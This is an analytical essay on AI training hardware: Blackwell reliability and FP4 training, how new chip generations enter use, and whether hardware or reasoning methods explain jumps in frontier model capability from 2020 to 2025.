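Blackwell had problems before developers could train anything on it. In August 2024 NVIDIA acknowledged that too few of the chips it was producing were usable, and changed the design. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the flaw was "100% Nvidia's fault", according to Xataka On's *Nvidia Stumbles Upon a New, Unexpected Issue*. Reports then followed that the 72-chip racks were overheating, and Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia redesigns 72 GPU AI server racks after Blackwell GPUs overheat* reported that NVIDIA had asked suppliers for several changes to the rack.

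Some manufacturers disputed this account, calling the rumours speculative and saying production was on schedule, according to Wccftech's *Taiwanese Server Manufacturers Deny Overheating Issues with NVIDIA’s GB200 AI Servers*. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*, citing the Financial Times, later reported that the racks had been delayed by technical problems, including overheating, leaking coolant, software bugs and faulty connections between chips. Shipments began at the end of the first quarter of 2025.

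Operators could not immediately complete large training runs on GB200 racks, even once the racks worked. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that nobody, including the most advanced operators, had yet been able to complete one. Developers were still using H100s, H200s and Google's TPUs for frontier training. The main weakness was the rack's backplane, the copper wiring that joins its 72 chips, which remained unreliable even after long testing. Operators also lacked good tools for finding faults. Patel and Nishball still considered the rollout only slightly slower than those of earlier generations, and expected large improvements by the end of the year.

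By one estimate, a GB200 costs 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100, so it must do at least 1.6 times as much useful work to be worth the money. In NVIDIA's benchmark results at the time, it was 2.2 times as fast as the H100. If an H100 cluster had a goodput of 90 per cent, a GB200 cluster would therefore need a goodput of about 65 per cent to break even. A new system with frequent faults could plausibly fall below that.

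The public record suggests that large runs became practical between late 2025 and the first half of 2026. NVIDIA published its report on the FP4-trained model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), in June, and the model's training data include code collected up to the end of September 2025. NVIDIA used GB200s for at least the last phase of pretraining, on very long texts. Training took about 7 × 10^24 FLOPs in total, roughly one per cent of Nesov's estimate for frontier models of 2025, so other developers may have had to solve harder reliability problems before training theirs.

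### One fault and 72 chips

The large scale-up domain that helps with memory and communication also spreads the effect of a fault. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes a GB300 NVL72 rack with 18 trays of four GPUs and nine trays of two switch chips. Each GPU has 18 links, one to each switch chip. When a GPU tray fails, the rack loses four GPUs, but when a switch chip fails, all 72 GPUs lose one of their links. If technicians have to shut down the rack to repair it, all 72 GPUs stop working, compared with eight in a Hopper server.

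At Llama 3's rate of interruptions, a rack would have a fault about once a month. If each fault took the rack out of service for a day, 3.4 per cent of the cluster's chips would be idle at any time. With eight-chip servers and the same repair time, the share would be 0.4 per cent.

Developers can reduce this loss by keeping spare chips inside each rack. A job that uses only 64 of the 72 chips can lose two trays and continue. Reserving eight chips sets aside 11 per cent of the rack, more than the 3.4 per cent lost in the example. The spares save more capacity than they use only if faults are over three times as frequent as in the example or repairs take over three days. Reserving them sacrifices less capacity if the job would leave those chips unused anyway, as in NVIDIA's benchmark run of Llama 3.1 405B, which used 64 chips in each rack.

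Other developers keep whole servers in reserve. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training the K2 model on 60 servers, with four spares to swap in whenever one failed. At Meta's scale, standby GPUs also avoid a wait of up to five minutes while the scheduling system finds replacements.

Reinforcement learning tolerates faults better than pretraining because most of the chips generate separate attempts. In one large Reflection run, about 80 per cent of the hardware generated attempts, and only about 16 per cent of failures forced the training job to restart. When a single fault disabled several NVL72 racks, the run lost about 7 per cent of the groups of attempts in one batch.

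### Errors that raise no alarm

Silent data corruption is rarer than ordinary failures but harder to deal with. Llama 3's training had six known cases. In Meta's later run on about 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers. Some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

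Checkpoints give less protection against silent errors, because a checkpoint saved after the error but before its discovery contains the damage. Developers must then go back to an older one. According to *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013), Young's formula still gives approximately the best interval between checkpoints when errors are rare and developers find them fairly quickly.

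Meta searches for bad servers by repeating the same training steps with all randomness removed, since a healthy server produces identical results each time. ByteDance's system checks for a fivefold jump in the loss or gradient size, as *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) explains, but by the time one appears, the error has already affected training.

New hardware requires extra checks. Before moving to a new cluster, Reflection trains a series of models of increasing size and confirms that their loss matches the loss on the old cluster. It also tests whether the step-by-step differences in loss between the two clusters average to zero. These checks delay the first serious run on a new chip, but they can prevent a much longer delay later.

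### How training works with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

Developers who want the full speed of a new chip may also have to adopt a less precise number format, which can make training unstable. The 4-bit format on Blackwell chips can represent only 0 and positive or negative 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. A model's parameters and gradients are often much smaller than 0.5, so the chip first divides them by a scaling factor.

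Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.03. Dividing it by a scaling factor of 0.005 gives 6, the top of the range. Another number in the block, 0.011, becomes 2.2, which rounds to 2 and stands for 0.010. A third, 0.001, becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. One unusually large number can therefore make small numbers in the same block round to zero, which is why small blocks work better. NVIDIA's format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 numbers with an 8-bit scaling factor for each block. The older industry format, MXFP4, uses blocks of 32, and its scaling factors can only be powers of two.

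Rounding can also introduce bias. If a gradient of 2.2 always rounds to 2, the error has the same direction every time and accumulates over many steps. Stochastic rounding avoids this by choosing 2 with 80 per cent probability and 3 with 20 per cent probability, so the average is still 2.2.

FP8 training needs less care because 8 bits can represent many more values. In the FP8 method NVIDIA used for comparison, each 128-by-128 block of weights shares a scaling factor, and only the first block of layers and the last two stay in BF16.

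### NVIDIA's experiments with FP4

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, once in FP8 and once in NVFP4. The NVFP4 version used stochastic rounding for gradients and kept 16 per cent of its linear layers, mostly near the end of the network, in BF16. Training diverged when every linear layer used FP4. NVIDIA also kept the master copy of the weights in 32 bits and mixed neighbouring numbers together before some multiplications to spread out extreme values.

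For most of the run, the loss was less than 1 per cent higher in NVFP4 than in FP8, but the gap grew to slightly more than 1.5 per cent at the end. Scores on most tests were nearly the same. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the model trained in NVFP4 scored 62.58 per cent and the one trained in FP8 scored 62.62. The NVFP4 model averaged 56.7 per cent on programming tests, against 59.5 for the FP8 model, though NVIDIA suspects that noise in the tests explains this difference.

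A loss gap of 1.5 per cent could cancel the speed gain from FP4. In a related experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, MXFP4's loss was about one percentage point further from BF16's than NVFP4's was, and MXFP4 needed 36 per cent more tokens to match NVFP4. By that rough conversion, making up 1.5 per cent would take about 1.6 times as much training, while NVIDIA measured FP4 as at most 1.4 times as fast as FP8 on the same GB200s. The test scores suggest a smaller penalty, and NVIDIA could narrow the gap by switching to BF16 for the final stage of training.

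Later results were more favourable to FP4. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA tried switching to an 8-bit format late in training. The loss improved but the test scores did not, so it kept NVFP4 to the end. With Nemotron 3 Ultra, it copied the model at three points in the run, continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and found that the average loss gap between the BF16 copies and the FP4 run was below 0.4 per cent. By the same rough conversion, closing this gap would take about 13 per cent more training, so FP4 keeps most of its advantage. The test probably understates the gap somewhat, because the BF16 copies had already been trained on trillions of tokens in FP4.

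Nemotron 3 Ultra also diverged twice. After about 8 trillion tokens, the loss began to rise because engineers had started summing some gradients in BF16 instead of 32-bit precision to reduce network traffic. Rounding erased small contributions from two auxiliary parts of the model. Training recovered after NVIDIA returned to an earlier checkpoint and restored the 32-bit sums.

The loss rose again at around 16 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA never found out why. Switching all the numbers to BF16 did not help, which suggests that FP4 was not the cause. Engineers went back to the checkpoint at 15 trillion tokens, began reducing the size of the training steps earlier than planned, and shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens. Llama 3 had few loss spikes and needed no such intervention, although it was a simpler model with no mixture of experts.

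### Why instability delays gains

FP4 followed the same pattern as the racks. Blackwell chips that could use it shipped in early 2025, NVIDIA published its 12-billion-parameter test that September, and the 550-billion-parameter model came out in June 2026. A developer with new chips therefore starts with more faults, weaker tools and unproven number formats.

Suppose a new chip is 2.5 times as fast as the old one, but its cluster has a goodput of 50 per cent instead of 90. At first the new cluster does only 1.4 times as much useful work as the old one. As engineers fix the faults, the figure rises towards 2.5, so the faults only delay part of the gain from the faster chip. Once a cluster reaches 90 per cent, even perfect reliability could make it only 1.11 times as productive, which is worth less than two weeks of progress.

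A delay could still produce an apparent jump if every developer stopped training large models while waiting for the new racks to work. Progress would slow, and the first models from the repaired clusters would stand out. But in August 2025 developers were still completing frontier runs on Hoppers and TPUs, so the trend did not depend on the new racks. Rubin's delay may also be shorter. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) describes the Rubin rack as the second generation of the same design, and operators have already learned to run the first.

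## How new chips enter use: gradual replacement and growing numbers

A new generation of chips brings a sudden improvement in specifications, but it raises a developer's computing capacity gradually, as factories make the chips and technicians install them. This takes years even when the hardware works well, and the older chips keep running in the meantime.

### From announcement to the bulk of installation

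The H100 and the GB200 reached customers on similar timetables. The later dates in the table come from Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales.

| Stage | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | March 2022 | March 2024 |
| First shipments | by October 2022 | late 2024 |
| The family takes over half of all spending on AI chips | second quarter of 2023 | second quarter of 2025 |
| The family makes up about half of NVIDIA's computing power | early 2024 | by October 2025 |

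Sales figures include chips that are not yet in use. NVIDIA recorded $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2025, before complete GB200 racks began shipping. NVIDIA may book a sale when a server manufacturer takes the chips, but the cloud company that later receives them still has to install them. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, though by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks.

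Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the gap between chips sold and chips in use. It counts them in H100-equivalents, which measure a chip by its 8-bit speed relative to an H100. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were in use by then if chips enter use one quarter after sale, or about 12 million if they take two quarters.

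Large sites take longer because no factory can produce all their parts at once. Jon Peddie Research reports that NVIDIA delivered over 1,000 racks a week during the Blackwell ramp, each with 72 chips. A site of 450,000 chips, the target for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, would take up all of that output for about six weeks. But dozens of customers share the output, and they also need buildings, power and cooling. Nesov estimates that manufacturing and construction for one type of system are spread over several months to two years, so the first fifth is ready well before the rest. By Nesov's account, GB200 racks came out in 2024, but sites drawing a gigawatt would be complete only in 2026.

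Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which counts chips in publicly known clusters, found 100,128 GB200 and GB300 chips in operation on 1 July 2026, another 308,640 being installed, and 1.66 million that companies had only announced. It found 460,904 Hoppers in operation. The count misses most of the industry, since NVIDIA had shipped about 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025. It also lags behind other estimates. It still listed about 110,000 chips at xAI's Colossus 2 as being installed, while Epoch AI's figures imply that the site had roughly 100,000 Blackwells running at the end of 2025. The count is therefore better evidence that big sites fill up in stages than of how many Blackwells were in use.

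### The new chips join the old ones

The next table shows the combined computing power of NVIDIA's AI chips as Hopper overtook Ampere. The shares come from Epoch AI, and the totals are sums of its figures for each chip family.

| Quarter | Ampere share | Hopper share | Total (10^21 FLOP/s) | Growth in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 86% | 3% | 0.97 | 14% |
| Q2 2023 | 82% | 9% | 1.07 | 10% |
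| Q3 2023 | 76% | 17% | 1.15 | 8% |
| Q4 2023 | 62% | 33% | 1.42 | 23% |
| Q1 2024 | 47% | 49% | 1.84 | 30% |
| Q2 2024 | 38% | 59% | 2.37 | 29% |
| Q3 2024 | 28% | 69% | 3.04 | 28% |
| Q4 2024 | 21% | 77% | 3.90 | 28% |

An H100 has 3.2 times the BF16 speed of an A100, yet total computing power never grew by more than 30 per cent in a quarter. Growth was slowest in the first three quarters of 2023, when Ampere sales were ending and few Hopper chips had shipped.

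Buyers mostly added Hopper chips to what they already had, and hardly any of the old chips left service. Between mid-2023 and the end of 2024, Ampere's computing power fell by only about 7 per cent, while its share fell from 82 to 21 per cent.

Blackwell spread faster than Hopper. By October 2025 NVIDIA had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Each Blackwell is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the 3 million Blackwells equal 7.5 million Hoppers. Counting the remaining Amperes as well, Blackwell made up about 60 per cent of the computing power of NVIDIA's chips a year after its first shipments, at least on paper. Hopper had reached a third after a similar time.

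Developers also keep training large models on older chips. Epoch AI looked at models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, and measured the time from each chip's release to the last such model trained on it. For the V100 (NVIDIA's main chip of 2017) and later designs, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. With a new family every two years, two families are normally in use for frontier training at once. The median is based on only five chip designs, and developers may adopt new chips sooner for the best model of the day than for the tenth largest.

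### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the length of the run and the utilisation. Epoch AI estimated how fast the first three factors grew among the ten largest models of each period since 2018.

| Source of growth | Increase per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 times | 33% |
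| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 27% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the three factors multiply. Utilisation perhaps also grew 1.1 times a year, based on data from only 22 models. Training compute grew about 4.2 times a year. This is slightly more than the product of the three rates because developers do not disclose every figure for every model.

Over two years, faster chips alone would have doubled training compute. The actual increase was about 17-fold.

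In more recent estimates, faster chips account for an even smaller share of the growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and its data show training time growing by a factor of 1.4 a year. If chips kept getting faster at the earlier rate, the number of chips used must have grown about 2.5-fold a year, and faster chips supplied only about a fifth of the growth. Lengthening runs stops helping at about nine months, because beyond that a developer does better to start later with better hardware and methods. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027.

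OpenAI's disclosures show that its data-centre power rose from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, the year Blackwell took over. That is a factor of 3.2. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity rose 4.5 times over the same period, from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. This suggests that better chips contributed a factor of roughly 1.4 and a larger fleet contributed the rest. The 1.4 is partly an assumption, because Epoch AI inferred OpenAI's mix of chips from NVIDIA's overall sales, but the factor could be much larger only if OpenAI had replaced most of its older chips.

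Single sites have also grown quickly without Blackwell. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest data centre rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025. Elon Musk's xAI set two of the records in between by building Colossus 1 with Hopper chips and then doubling it. Amazon's Indiana site for Anthropic then overtook it with Trainium2 chips.

### The same growth in dollars

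Nesov divides the growth in training compute between spending and price-performance, the amount of computing a dollar buys. A 2024 training system had about 100,000 H100s, cost $4–5 billion and could train a model with about 3 × 10^26 FLOPs. In early 2025 Nesov expected the Abilene site to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwells in 2026, cost $22–35 billion and be able to train a model with about 4 × 10^27 FLOPs. Compute would grow about 14-fold in two years, while the cost would grow about sixfold. Price-performance accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.2, or 30 per cent of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

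These figures describe what a system could do if its owner devoted it to one run. Nesov's later estimates of the compute actually used in pretraining rise only 6.5 times between the 2024 and 2026 models, which would raise price-performance's share of the growth to about 40 per cent. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. Compute grew about 4.2 times a year, so spending accounts for about 60 per cent of that growth and price-performance for about 40 per cent. In all three estimates, chips account for a substantial minority of the growth.

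The division matters most if spending stops rising. If the cost of a frontier training system grows sixfold every two years, it would reach about $150 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the first figure barely plausible and the second unaffordable unless companies pool their money or AI becomes far more profitable. With a constant budget, compute would grow only 2.2-fold every two years, about 3.3 times slower on a logarithmic scale.

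Ho and colleagues estimate that growth in training compute supplies a little under half of the frontier's yearly progress. If compute growth fell to a third or less of its current rate, progress would slow by about a third, assuming algorithms kept improving as before. Algorithms might also improve more slowly, because researchers need compute for experiments. New chips would then supply nearly all the growth in compute, so the differences between generations would be easier to see. But each step would be smaller than the increase developers now get from chips and spending together.

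In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The two companies can also grow by taking a larger share of the world's working AI compute, of which they had roughly 15 to 20 per cent at the end of 2025. If they start with 20 per cent and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's stock triples, their share reaches about 80 per cent within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its annual investment, which is already approaching $1 trillion.

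Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

### Why performance per dollar rises smoothly

Chip performance has risen much faster than chip prices. Epoch AI calculates that a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much, adjusted for inflation, as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, and delivers about 200 times the performance. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance, a gain of nearly 50 per cent a year over nine years.

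Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so an FP4 operation counts half as much as an FP8 one. This measure still favours the GB300, whose FP4 speed is unusually high. Using its BF16 speed instead would reduce the 200 to about 130.

The average for all chips sold in a quarter is

performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units) / Σ(price × units)

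where the sums run over every type of chip. This is equivalent to weighting each chip's performance per dollar by its share of spending. If an old chip scores 1.0 and a new one 1.8, and buyers spend a fifth of their money on the new one, the average is 1.16. It approaches 1.8 only as the old chip disappears from the order books.

The table shows this for Blackwell. The averages are calculated from Epoch AI's figures for each chip, with an H100 at its 2025 price set to 1.

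| Quarter | Spending on H100 and H200 | Spending on Blackwell | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 71% | 0% | 1.03 |
| Q4 2024 | 51% | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q1 2025 | 21% | 47% | 1.60 |
| Q2 2025 | 14% | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q3 2025 | 7% | 72% | 2.27 |
| Q4 2025 | 1% | 79% | 2.32 |

The GB200 offered 1.9 times the performance per dollar of the H100 as soon as it went on sale, but average performance per dollar never rose by more than 25 per cent in a quarter. Progress was still uneven, and the new family's effect is visible in the data. The average grew only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then more than doubled in five quarters.

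Changes in spending can hide or outweigh such a spurt. During 2023, average performance per dollar hardly changed, but the computing power bought each quarter quadrupled from the first quarter to the last because buyers spent four times as much. Much of the money went on H100s, but the surge followed the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Over the five quarters of the Blackwell changeover, performance per dollar grew by a factor of 2.2 and spending by a factor of 1.9, so the computing power bought each quarter again grew about fourfold, but over a longer period.

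A gap between chip families can also slow supply. Epoch AI found that new capacity had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It saw weak signs of a further slowdown, which might reflect a "lull between generations". NVIDIA had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

These figures have two limits. Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their suppliers, while NVIDIA's prices include its margin. This is partly why Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 in late 2025 and the GB300 only 2.3. The figures also count only peak arithmetic, not memory or the links between chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to serve AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6 times. At least for serving, the supply of useful capacity has therefore changed faster than the sales data show.

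### The first fraction of a new build-out

Progress from one model to the next can be uneven even when the supply of chips grows smoothly. When each build-out is several times larger than the last, a small part of it can match all the capacity its owner had before. Forty thousand GB200s can do arithmetic as fast as the 100,000 H100s in Nesov's 2024 system, but would be less than a tenth of the chips planned for Abilene. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first 28 per cent of the capacity OpenAI added in 2025 equalled its whole fleet at the end of 2024.

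TPUs are an even larger example. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. That is more than the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s that Google DeepMind was using in total at the end of 2025, though DeepMind shares the new chips with Google's other businesses and cloud customers.

A developer also has good reason to reserve the first chips for one flagship model. The old chips are already in use serving customers, and there are too few new ones to offer a much larger model to everyone. Nesov therefore expects developers to use early racks for reinforcement learning, where the larger scale-up domain lets a big model generate its attempts faster. By the time the model is ready, the rest of the racks are arriving and can be used to serve it. If the model is released sooner, the developer can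 limit demand with high prices or usage caps. Benchmark scores would then jump suddenly, even though most users would get the model gradually.

How far such a model would exceed the trend depends on timing. The first fifth of the Abilene site would be 90,000 GB200s, equal to 225,000 H100s, or 2.25 times the 2024 system. Training compute grows fourfold a year, so an increase of that size normally takes seven months. A flagship trained on those chips for the usual time would beat the trend only if it came out less than seven months after its predecessor. If the developer instead waited for two-fifths of the site and still released the model seven months after its predecessor, it would have twice the expected compute, which is worth a little under three months of overall progress.

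A company can also get more compute for a large training run without a new generation of chips. In 2024 OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final training runs, so it could have enlarged a flagship run by postponing some experiments. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of Anthropic's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. Most of those chips were Hoppers already in operation. The early GB200 racks, by contrast, were the least reliable, which made them risky to use for a company's most important run.

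The larger scale-up domain is harder to replicate with old chips. If reinforcement learning on a model with trillions of parameters is impractically slow on eight-chip servers, even a few thousand early racks could let a developer train a model that it could not have trained in the same time on any number of Hoppers. But developers would still receive racks, finish training and release models in different months, so sharp gains by individual companies could add up to a fairly even rise at the frontier.

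## Models and chips from 2020 to 2025

Capability could still jump even though new chips are installed gradually, because a developer can reserve its first new chips for one flagship model. The models released before Blackwell provide a more direct check. In those years, NVIDIA's customers moved from the V100 to the A100 and then to the H100, while Google trained its models on successive generations of TPUs.

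The table lists models whose chips or training compute are reasonably well known, with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). "Est." marks chips and compute figures that come from outside estimates or leaks. The developers disclosed the rest. All ECI scores are estimates.

| Model | Release | Chip | Training compute (FLOPs) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | V100 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 104.6 |
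| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | TPU v4 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 114.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | A100 (est.) | 2.1 × 10^25 (est.) | 126.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | H100 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, updated | September 2024 | TPU v4 | – | 132.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024 | Trillium | – | 135.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | H100 (est.) | 1.2–5.6 × 10^26 (est.) | 137.6 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | H100 | 4.6 × 10^26 (est.) | 139.1 |
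| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | TPU v5p | – | 144.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | H100 (est.) | 5 × 10^26 (est.) | 146.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | – | 6.6 × 10^25 (est.) | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | TPUs of 2024 and 2025 (est.) | – | 153.1 |

GPT-3 has no score, so its row uses the score of InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The InstructGPT and PaLM scores come from Epoch AI's extension of the index to older models, and both are very uncertain. InstructGPT's plausible range is 80 to 112. The table omits compute figures that Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores, because using them to explain the same scores would be circular.

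### GPT-4 and the A100

GPT-4 is the usual example of a jump in capability. It used about 68 times as much training compute as GPT-3, but an A100 does 16-bit arithmetic only 2.5 times as fast as a V100. The remaining factor of 27 came from more chips, longer training and better utilisation. According to leaked figures in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. Cottier and colleagues estimate that this hardware cost $800 million to buy.

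The timing also fits poorly with the idea that new chips produce sudden gains in model quality. GPT-4 came out nearly three years after the A100 and about five months after NVIDIA began shipping the H100.

Whether GPT-4 departed from the trend depends on which trend line is used. In the extended index, GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022 and GPT-4 scored 125.8 a year later, a gain of 7 points that is slightly below the period's average of 8 a year. But GPT-3.5's score is also uncertain. If its true value was 112, GPT-4 was about eight months ahead of the trend.

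A line from Epoch AI's September 2026 update, drawn through GPT-4 and the later non-reasoning models, gives a similar figure. GPT-4 is 3 points above that line, or about six months ahead. Much of that lead reflects the following year, when the best score rose by only 0.3 points.

Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, was a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that the long lead could mean that GPT-4 was an outlier or that competition was weaker then. The size of rivals' training runs supports both explanations. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, the model that overtook GPT-4, used a similar amount of training compute, so rivals seem to have needed a year to organise a run as large as OpenAI's.

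New chips did not shorten GPT-4's year in the lead. During that year, Hopper's share of the computing power of NVIDIA's AI chips rose from 3 per cent to nearly half. If a faster chip were enough to produce a jump in model quality, that jump should have followed soon afterwards.

### The first large H100 runs

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was one of the first models of this size with a fully documented training run on H100s. It came out 16 months after GPT-4, used 1.8 times GPT-4's estimated compute, and scored 3 points higher. That put it about five months behind the frontier trend.

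The next training runs were much larger. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is 6 to 27 times GPT-4's compute. OpenAI disclosed little, but *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* interprets a remark in the company's announcement as a hint of a tenfold increase. According to Tom's Hardware, Elon Musk said that xAI used 100,000 H100s for Grok 3 and ten times the compute of Grok 2.

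Many observers found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered it worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI, about four months ahead of the trend for non-reasoning models. But an updated version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 137.1 a month later and probably used less than a thirtieth of the compute.

From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the score rose by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 by about 10 (8 to 15, depending on the compute estimate). Both figures include gains from better algorithms and data, so they overstate the effect of compute alone. The similar rates suggest that GPT-4.5 was a normal result for a large run and disappointed people because cheaper methods had meanwhile produced better models.

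Memory limits are another possible explanation. GPT-4.5 may have been too large to run efficiently on Hopper's eight-chip servers, which would also have slowed reinforcement learning. Its price is consistent with this. OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens, more than the $120 it had charged for the most expensive version of GPT-4. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* noted that many analysts expected Blackwell's larger memory to bring the price down. But OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, and the high price could instead reflect a large number of active parameters.

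### Google's models as a comparison

Google changed chips on a different schedule, and its models did not clearly jump in quality when it did. It trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on TPU v4, a 2021 design. Between May and September 2024, updates raised the model's score from 127.2 to 132.7 without a new chip generation. Google then trained Gemini 2.0 on Trillium, which is several times faster per chip, but the first Gemini 2.0 release was only about two months ahead of the non-reasoning trend.

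Gemini 2.5 Pro followed less than four months later and scored 9 points higher, although Google trained it on TPU v5p, an older chip than Trillium. The main difference was that Gemini 2.5 Pro was a reasoning model. TPU v5p has more memory per chip than Trillium, but memory alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because other developers' reasoning models improved by similar amounts.

### The acceleration of 2024

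The clearest change in the data is that progress sped up from 2024. Epoch AI measured this using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It selected the 17 models that set a new record and fitted two straight lines to them, testing 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines met. The best fit was 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

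The bent line fitted better than a single straight one, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. It also fitted better in 80 to 90 per cent of 2,000 resampled versions of the data, depending on the penalty. The date and size of the bend are less certain. The 90 per cent interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the later slope could be from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. The analysis did not test a smooth exponential curve, which has no bend.

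The hardware explanation is strongest around April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Hopper chips had just reached half of NVIDIA's installed computing power. The investor Gavin Baker says Hopper took 6 to 12 months to outperform Ampere, so models that benefited from it would have begun to appear at about this time. Non-reasoning models did improve quickly that year, with their best score rising by almost 8 points between February and October, a rate of 12 a year.

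Gemini 1.5 Pro is the main evidence against this explanation. On a three-year-old chip design, it gained as much as its rivals that summer and held the record among non-reasoning models in September. The early date may also come partly from the method, which required the two lines to meet, so a sudden rise in late 2024 would move the bend earlier.

The April 2026 study in which Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures allowed for such a rise. The measures were:

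- the ECI
- the time horizon from the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time
- an index of several mathematics tests
- an index based on the machine-learning tasks of WeirdML

The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. They fitted each curve to the early data, tested its predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a flexible curve that matches past data but predicts badly.

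On the first three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the fit alone cannot prove that reasoning methods caused the acceleration. WeirdML, the exception, allows only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have trained models for.

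In the September 2026 update, the trend line for reasoning models starts nearly 5 points above the line for other models in September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate. The full version of o1, released that December, was about 16 months ahead of the non-reasoning trend. It departed from the trend far more than GPT-4 or GPT-4.5 did, and it came out before Blackwell shipped in volume.

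### Reasoning methods on existing chips

Several pairs of models show how much the change of method could improve models without new hardware. In one pair, o1 scored 13 points higher than the version of GPT-4o released a month earlier. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and estimates that the additional training used 1 to 30 per cent as much compute as training the base model.

DeepSeek's case is better documented. The company built its reasoning model R1 from DeepSeek-V3, using about 18 per cent more compute on the same kind of chip. R1 came out 25 days after V3 and scored 6.6 points higher, a gain that would have taken about a year at the earlier rate of progress.

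GPT-5 shows the same effect at the frontier. It probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but scored 12 points higher. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning methods let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, though the figure varies by benchmark. If that is about right, reasoning methods made a bigger difference than Hopper and Blackwell, which together made chips eight times faster in BF16.

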